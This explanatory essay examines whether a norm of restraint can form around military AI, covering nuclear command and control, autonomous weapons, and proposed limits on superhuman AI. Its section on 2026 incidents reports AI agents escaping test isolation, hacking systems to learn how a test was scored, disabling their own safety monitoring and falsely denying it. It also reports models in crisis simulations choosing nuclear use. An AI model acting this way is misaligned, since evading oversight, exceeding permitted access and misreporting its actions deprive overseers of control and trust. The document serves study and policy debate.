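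In 2026 there were new assurances about human control but few new rules. In February a senior US defence official told The Washington Post that keeping a human in the loop was still Pentagon policy, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. In July a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that there were still no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms, and that the nuclear states had not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. In November, governments meeting under the CCW, the UN convention whose parties discuss autonomous weapons, agreed only to hold more talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

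### AI before the launch decision

A promise to keep launch under human control does not cover most nuclear operations. Shanahan describes the decision to launch as the end of a long process that includes monitoring threats, planning strikes, consulting advisers and transmitting orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into such systems or into its formal decision procedures, but he thought its indirect use in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

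AI use has grown since then. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making but keep it subordinate to human authority. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) quotes the new commander, who said a year later that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting data. Kimball also writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control.

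Suppose one AI system classifies a warning as genuine, another draws up a list of options, and a president picks one. This would keep the Biden–Xi promise because a human made the decision, but the president may have had little chance to judge independently. Kimball and Shanahan both worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, which is likely to be worst when time is short.

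*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in autumn 1983, even though humans still made every decision. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and did not pass the report on. Better software might prevent such false alarms, which is an argument for using AI in early warning, but it might also make officers less likely to doubt the computer.

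Governments can gradually hand more of the judgement to machines without crossing the line they have drawn, which is a problem for a tradition of restraint. Nuclear non-use avoids this problem, because a state either attacks with a nuclear weapon or does not. The word "informing" in the 2022 paper could cover some of this gradual change, if anyone held the three governments to it.

### Perimeter and the problem of seeing a breach

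The Soviet Union came closest to automating launch with its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still working. It treated a broken link as a sign that the leaders were dead and transferred launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.

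Perimeter is a hard case because that officer still had to act, so on a strict reading the Soviet Union kept human control of nuclear launch. But an automated system triggered the transfer of the decision from the country's leaders to the officer, who would know almost nothing except that a nuclear war had apparently begun. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the system fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin likewise argued in 2019 that the United States needed its own automated response system because newer weapons leave so little time to react.

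The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. Because the project was secret, foreign opinion played no part in the decision, which is rare in cases of abstention. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, when the American specialist Bruce Blair described it. The choice may have come from conviction, fear of malfunction, or the reluctance of powerful people to hand their authority to a machine. That reluctance helps explain why the promise to keep humans in control of launch has been easy to make, since a leader gives up little by promising to keep control.

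The biggest difference between human control of launch and nuclear non-use is visibility. Outsiders would not see a change to the software in a command bunker. Even after a launch, investigators might be unable to establish whether a person or a program had decided, and by then a damaged reputation would matter little compared with the launch itself. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. This would give outsiders some evidence to judge, but it would require governments to open some of their most closely guarded systems.

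A state that wanted to frighten an opponent with an automatic launch system would have to announce the system and persuade the opponent that it was switched on. Concern for its reputation could therefore restrain such a state much more than one that automates secretly, as insurance.

### The case for automating a threat

Schwartz and Horowitz make the strongest prudential argument against restraint. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out would be ruinous for the state that made them. That prospect would not stop a machine from launching unless it were programmed to hold back. Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to two drivers heading straight for each other, one of whom can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. An automatic launch system would similarly limit a state's ability to back down.

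Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read a more explicit threat, that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions a human would still have to order the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically.

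| Experiment | Participants | Automated threat compared with a human-controlled nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | Perceived chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher; 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, against 10.9% |
| February 2024, with milder wording | About 1,060 members of the public | Still more credible, but no statistically significant difference in willingness to defy it |
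| October 2024 | 117 members of parliament | No significant difference in credibility (39.1% against 38.5%); support for defying it about 9 points lower |

The politicians did not think the automated threat more likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less certain of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit nuclear threat.

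Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous, warn that they could raise the risk of nuclear use, and suggest international agreements to limit them. Among the public, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a state that made them might face a better-armed opponent later. The experiments measured only how the targets of a threat might react, not whether a leader would be willing to give up control to make one.

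The experiments show that a state could gain something by acting, and they offer some evidence about dread. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, but it made no significant difference among the politicians. If politicians fear the technology less than their voters do, restraint will have to depend more on public opinion.

Automating nuclear launch also threatens the older tradition of non-use. Self-deterrence requires a decision-maker who expects to suffer for ordering a launch, and an automatic system removes that person from the decision. Governments that keep humans in charge of launch therefore preserve one of the conditions that allowed the tradition to form.

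### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI models make such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Their makers released all three in 2025 and have since replaced them with stronger models. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

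At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

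Jensen and colleagues published very different figures in August 2026. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the framing, and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, although threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8% to 22%. The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

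Both studies included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a game counted toward the 95% figure if it included a nuclear strike on any turn. The models in those games were also trying to beat an opponent, whereas in the benchmark they gave one recommendation at a time. The 95% figure is best read as evidence about long, competitive games, and the 2% figure as evidence about isolated questions.

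Both results provide little evidence of whether a human norm is strong or weak. Payne suggests that the taboo may depend partly on fear, such as the fear Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962, and that models reason about nuclear war without it. A model also has no country to lose, no standing among allies, and no survivors to face. Any restraint it shows may reflect what people have written about nuclear weapons or how its makers trained it. Neither study compared the models with human players of the same scenarios, and people surveyed about fictional wars have also been fairly willing to use nuclear weapons.

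The simulations are more informative about the use of AI for advice. A government that uses a model to draft options cannot assume that those options will reflect its leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons, or that the model will give the same answer each time. This is a reason to care about the stages before launch, which the narrower promises don't cover.

### Limits on superhuman AI

Companies have less precedent for limiting AI that people cannot control. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender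 human control.

A tradition of restraint needs an act that people can recognize. "Building AI that people cannot control" describes a result that a company might discover only afterwards. The proposal tries to solve this by substituting a measurable step, passing an agreed limit without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

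Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. A laboratory could presumably use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at planning or hacking while its text prediction stayed below the limit, so outsiders monitoring the agreed number could miss the dangerous change.

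Even with a good measure, moving limits would be a problem. Every year without a nuclear attack adds to the same precedent because the forbidden act stays the same. With rising limits, a company that stopped at one level this year may be allowed to pass it the next, so companies would form a habit of asking first. That habit could still be valuable, but it resembles a licensing system more than a tradition of non-use, and someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

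As of early December 2026, the AI laboratories had not agreed on any limits, so none had yet kept to an agreed limit that it was able to exceed. A company that held back alone could lose customers and researchers to its rivals. A joint limit might suit the leading companies better because it could slow their competitors as well as reduce the danger. Nuclear non-proliferation served the superpowers in much the same way. Competitors left out of the negotiations would no doubt notice the advantage to the leaders.

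### Whether the 2026 incidents could teach danger

In Paul's account, people learned to dread nuclear weapons by seeing what they did. The closest equivalent for AI is a series of incidents in 2026 involving agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

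Other cases were smaller but more directly about human control. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so.

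The incidents did have consequences for OpenAI. The company called the July attack a "warning shot", and California sued it in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman made their proposal two weeks after the lawsuit, though the timing alone doesn't show that the lawsuit led to the proposal.

Hiroshima is still a poor comparison. Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. An agent that hacks a website to learn how a test is marked gives little idea of what a superhuman system might do. The Bikini test is a closer parallel, since it was also an experiment that harmed people outside its intended limits. But the fallout at Bikini frightened people who already knew what an atomic bomb had done to two cities. No comparable disaster preceded the AI incidents, so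 people can more easily dismiss them as software faults. OpenAI said that the October behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, although it had no satisfying explanation.

Outsiders also relied heavily on OpenAI for information. The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, which made it look worse than a company that had published none. If companies that disclose such incidents suffer more reputational damage than those that hide them, they will have less reason to publish the cases from which people might learn to fear the danger.

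## Autonomous weapons and AI targeting

Several armed forces already have autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. AI systems that recommend targets to people seem to be more widely used. Restraint on either would have to develop after use had begun, whereas no state is known to have delegated a nuclear launch decision to a machine.

### What armed forces already use

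Many established autonomous weapons are defensive. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) lists the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, the Russian Kashtan and Israel's Iron Dome among weapons that operate without direct human intervention. All three shoot down incoming missiles or rockets, which leave people little time to decide.

Israel's Harpy is an offensive loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka write in *Algorithmic Aversion?* that it detects enemy radars and dives into them, and that the people who launched it can't call it off once it dives.

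There is less evidence of weapons selecting and attacking people on their own. South Korea has used a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North. With its heat and motion sensors and automatic gun, it could in theory find and shoot a person unaided, but Bode and Huelss could not establish how easily soldiers could switch it to that mode. In April 2016 Azerbaijan reportedly hit a bus with a Harop, a relative of the Harpy that its maker advertises as autonomous. The Harop has several modes, so the attack alone doesn't show that software selected the bus. A UN panel on Libya reported in 2021 on drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had killed anyone.

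By November 2026, according to the Associated Press, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. Activists who want a ban have no reason to understate the problem, so their account is probably a fair upper estimate of what outsiders can detect.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that American air strikes on Iran in 2026 relied on AI-enabled target selection, which helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. Reports of civilian casualties followed. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the software included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's Claude model to assess intelligence and plan strikes.

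Autonomous weapons can be hard to distinguish from systems that only recommend targets. The roboticist Noel Sharkey describes five levels of human control over a weapon. At the highest level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking. At a lower level, they choose from a program's list of suggestions, and lower still, the program chooses and gives them a limited time to object. An officer who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may exercise less judgement than the word "recommend" implies.

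### Acts that states could still leave undone

A tradition of non-use depends on a record that each government inherits and would be blamed for ending. Nobody inherits such a record for AI targeting. An army that declined to use it would just be an army without a common tool, and an army that adopted it would not be the first. Paul's mechanism could still work on narrower acts that remain rare or unknown:

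- attacks on people, as opposed to missiles or radars, in which software alone chooses the target
- autonomous attacks in towns, where fighters and civilians mix
- the release of large armed swarms that nobody can recall. The US military tested a swarm of 103 small drones by January 2017, but only to demonstrate how they flew and coordinated.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has taken a similar position since 2021. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest.

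All of these acts are harder to detect than a nuclear attack. A drone strike leaves the same crater whether a person or a program picked the target, and the evidence sits in a software log that the attacker controls. Bode and Huelss add that many existing weapons are arguably one software update away from greater autonomy. A state could therefore abandon restraint without building, buying or moving anything a satellite would notice.

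### How repeated use can create a norm

Most research on norms, including Tannenwald's on nuclear weapons, concentrates on how standards emerge from public debate among campaigners and governments about what is right. Bode and Huelss instead study what armed forces do when they develop, test and use a weapon. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, such as efficiency and obedience to orders, which concern what works within an organization.

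A drone that has to send data to an operator and wait for the command to fire is vulnerable during the delay, and an enemy can jam the link. An officer who removes the operator is solving a practical problem. Once enough officers have done so, it becomes the normal way to fight, and rivals feel pressure to copy it. Bode and Huelss suggest that the logic of consequences can then "spill" into the logic of appropriateness, so that people come to regard an efficient practice as legitimate, especially if it protects their own troops.

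Their main example is American warfare with human-piloted drones. The practice never met the two tests of customary international law, consistent conduct by states and a belief that the law demands or allows it. It still created a status quo that other states could exploit and critics found hard to challenge. In a 2013 poll, 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets judged a threat to the country.

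Repeated use could normalise military AI in much the same way that, in Paul's account, repeated abstention established the tradition of nuclear non-use. In both cases, states first act out of calculation and later come to see the habit as proper. But the nuclear abstentions Paul describes took place before an audience that voiced opinions about them, while armed forces adopt new procedures largely out of public view. A few heavy users may also be enough to make a weapon ordinary, whereas the tradition of non-use depends on every nuclear power continuing to abstain, because a single nuclear attack could end it.

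Using a weapon does not always normalize it, however. Gas became more notorious after its use in the First World War, and armies routinely laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them in 1997. Stigma can also fade, as when Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave that treaty in 2025. Mine victims were easy to recognize as such, and many were hurt years after the fighting. Someone killed by an autonomous drone looks like any other drone casualty, which makes it harder for use to lead to stigma.

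Bode and Huelss also concede that military habits can work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, and the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. In 2012 it adopted Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive as a moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out that officials could waive its restrictions, which made it as much a procedure for approving such weapons as a promise to abstain from them.

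### The dignity argument

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, wants a treaty before autonomous weapons spread. Some of its supporters' objections depend on the state of the technology, such as the concern that today's systems may confuse a civilian with a fighter. Supporters also argue from dignity that even a machine that never made a mistake would wrong the person it killed, because it would treat a human being as a data point and could not understand what it was taking away. The campaign calls the wider problem "digital dehumanisation".

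A critic can answer that people killed by an artillery shell aren't considered as individuals either. Defenders of the argument would presumably say that a person decided to fire the shell and chose where to aim it. That difference is real, but it places the wrong more in the absence of a human decision than in the victim's experience. The argument then resembles the separate worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for an attack that nobody chose or foresaw. Opponents of that worry reply that commanders and programmers are still answerable for releasing the weapon.

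If the dignity argument persuades people, it could support something like Tannenwald's taboo, since better sensors would not weaken it. Campaigners often cite polls as evidence that people are persuaded. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports a December 2020 Ipsos poll, commissioned by the campaign against these weapons, in which 62% of respondents in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, 21% supported them and 17% were unsure. In an earlier poll, covered in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*, opponents outnumbered supporters in the United States (52% to 24%), Russia (59% to 18%) and China (60% to 32%). Israelis were evenly split, and Indians were in favour by 50% to 37%. According to Amnesty International, 66% of the opponents in that earlier poll were most concerned that machines "should not be allowed to kill",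 while 54% thought the weapons would be unaccountable.

### Whether people object to machines or to mistakes

Survey respondents give up nothing by stating a moral objection to autonomous weapons, so Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans to choose between two drones. In their scenario, a commander in a UN-mandated operation against insurgents could send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Participants read one of five versions, which varied the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and whether military leaders took explicit responsibility for civilian deaths, and then said which drone they preferred. A follow-up survey measured how much violations of human dignity troubled them.

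Americans were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but their preferences moved rapidly and significantly toward it when its risk of misidentifying a target was even slightly lower than the human-operated drone's. Telling people that commanders would be responsible made no detectable difference, and there was only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition. Michael Horowitz had earlier found that opposition softened in a similar way when autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives.

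The result may hold across countries. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, repeated the approach in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. PRCP's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* explains that earlier experiments had mostly used American respondents and often terrorist targets, which could have inflated approval. In the new study, people in all four countries reacted similarly to information about errors, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect.

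The dignity objection persists, though. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept it, but that belief had little bearing on their views of military AI in general. Belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support across the six uses. The objection therefore seems to apply to fully autonomous lethal force, and mostly not to AI that helps a human choose targets.

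If autonomous weapons become more accurate, the objection that they make mistakes will weaken and could turn into a demand for them, much as a norm against killing civilians might come to favour more precise nuclear weapons. People could also worry less about responsibility as accidents become rarer, even if the legal problem remains. Only the dignity objection should be unaffected, and it appears to persuade the fewest people.

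The experiment has two limitations. Participants knew the error rates, whereas the public in a real war will mostly hear them from the military or the manufacturer. The experiment also concerned a single drone, so it leaves out how total harm could rise, even with better accuracy, if AI makes strikes cheaper and faster and so more frequent. For example, 100 strikes with a 10% error rate hit ten wrong targets, and 1,000 strikes with a 5% error rate hit fifty.

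### The vote in New York and the words in Geneva

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and nine countries abstained. An instrument need not be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better figure, counted midway through the CCW's review conference in November.

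That conference brought together the convention's 128 parties, which decide by consensus. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a legal disagreement underlying this split. Austria and Pakistan hold that the laws of war already require human control and judgement, at least implicitly. The United States considers human control and judgement useful guidance for obeying the law, but not requirements in themselves.

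*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed on the last night. Løvold works for an organization that campaigns for new law, but the changes are visible in the drafts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

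The parties now have two years to develop an instrument whose legal force is undecided. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow under regulation. Many states already favour that two-part structure. But a ban on weapons that cannot comply with existing law will change little until governments agree on which weapons those are, and any one government can still block that agreement.

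### What refusal has cost

American policy moved further from restraint during 2026. Hiebert reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on removing bureaucratic barriers to military AI, with uses ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to destroying it). At a February summit in Spain on responsible military AI, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration. The United States had signed the previous declaration in 2024 but refused to sign this one. China, Russia and Israel also refused. China has at times supported some form of ban while its army tries to automate much of warfare.

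Paul would expect the holdouts' reputations to suffer for this. Voting alongside North Korea and Belarus looks bad by most standards, and it put the United States at odds with Belgium, a NATO ally. Yet the United States and Russia got the wording they wanted, and there is little sign that either lost an ally or a contract because of the criticism. A vote tests the theory only indirectly, since the nuclear powers also refused binding promises and still refrained from using nuclear weapons. Wartime use is a more direct test. After the Iran strikes, reports of civilian deaths renewed public concern about AI targeting, but anyone condemning the use of AI has to separate the software's contribution from the decision to bomb at all.

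Among AI companies, the penalty fell on the one that showed restraint. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until the models could be relied on not to hit civilians or friendly troops. On 27 February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. OpenAI signed a replacement deal the same day. Hiebert records one negative consequence for OpenAI, the resignation of the executive who oversaw its robotics team. Customers and recruits may also have reacted, but government rewards for the less restrictive supplier can outweigh considerable disapproval.

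OpenAI's national security chief said that its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. This limit still allows a model to recommend targets from a data centre. Anthropic's refusal did not rule that out either. American forces reportedly used Claude in the Iran operations within hours of the designation. Anthropic's stated condition on weapons concerned error, so it too would weaken as accuracy improved.

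After employees protested in 2018 against Google's work on Project Maven, the forerunner of the system used in Iran, the company let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Concern for its reputation among its own staff restrained the company while rivals were not yet competing hard for military work.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

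Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). Norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon even when states have reasons to want it. Organized communities of experts can start arms control by persuading governments that it serves their interests. Complex military systems will have unforeseen accidents, so promises of meaningful human control give much less protection than they appear to.

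The lesson about accidents is the best supported of the three. The American Patriot air defence system has several times mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and software that learns from data makes errors that are hard to predict. The other two lessons look weaker than they did in 2019. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is an institution, but its consensus rule lets the states that most need persuading block an agreement. AI researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, much as physicists had warned about the bomb, but many of the leading experts now work for companies that compete for defence contracts.

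The timing also differs, because campaigners against autonomous weapons are asking for restraint before any disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The political scientist Denise Garcia, whom Bode and Huelss quote, observes that history "works against preventive norm making" because states usually react to technology after the fact. There is at least one exception, the 1995 protocol in which the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. China cited that protocol in 2016 as a model for autonomous weapons. But a blinding laser was a narrow device with one easily imagined injury, whereas engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and people still disagree about its worst effects.

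A norm can forbid one use of a technology without forbidding the technology itself. This answers the broader objection that no norm could forbid AI because it is a general technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb. People do tend to see AI that way, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience of it may shape opinion on its military use more than fear of killer robots does. But states banned chemical weapons and kept the chemical industry, and the protocol on blinding lasers still allows laser rangefinders. The rule "No machine shall choose a person to kill" is similarly specific. It is harder to enforce, because inspectors can test a shell for nerve agent, but a drone that has a human operator when they inspect it may not have one later that day.
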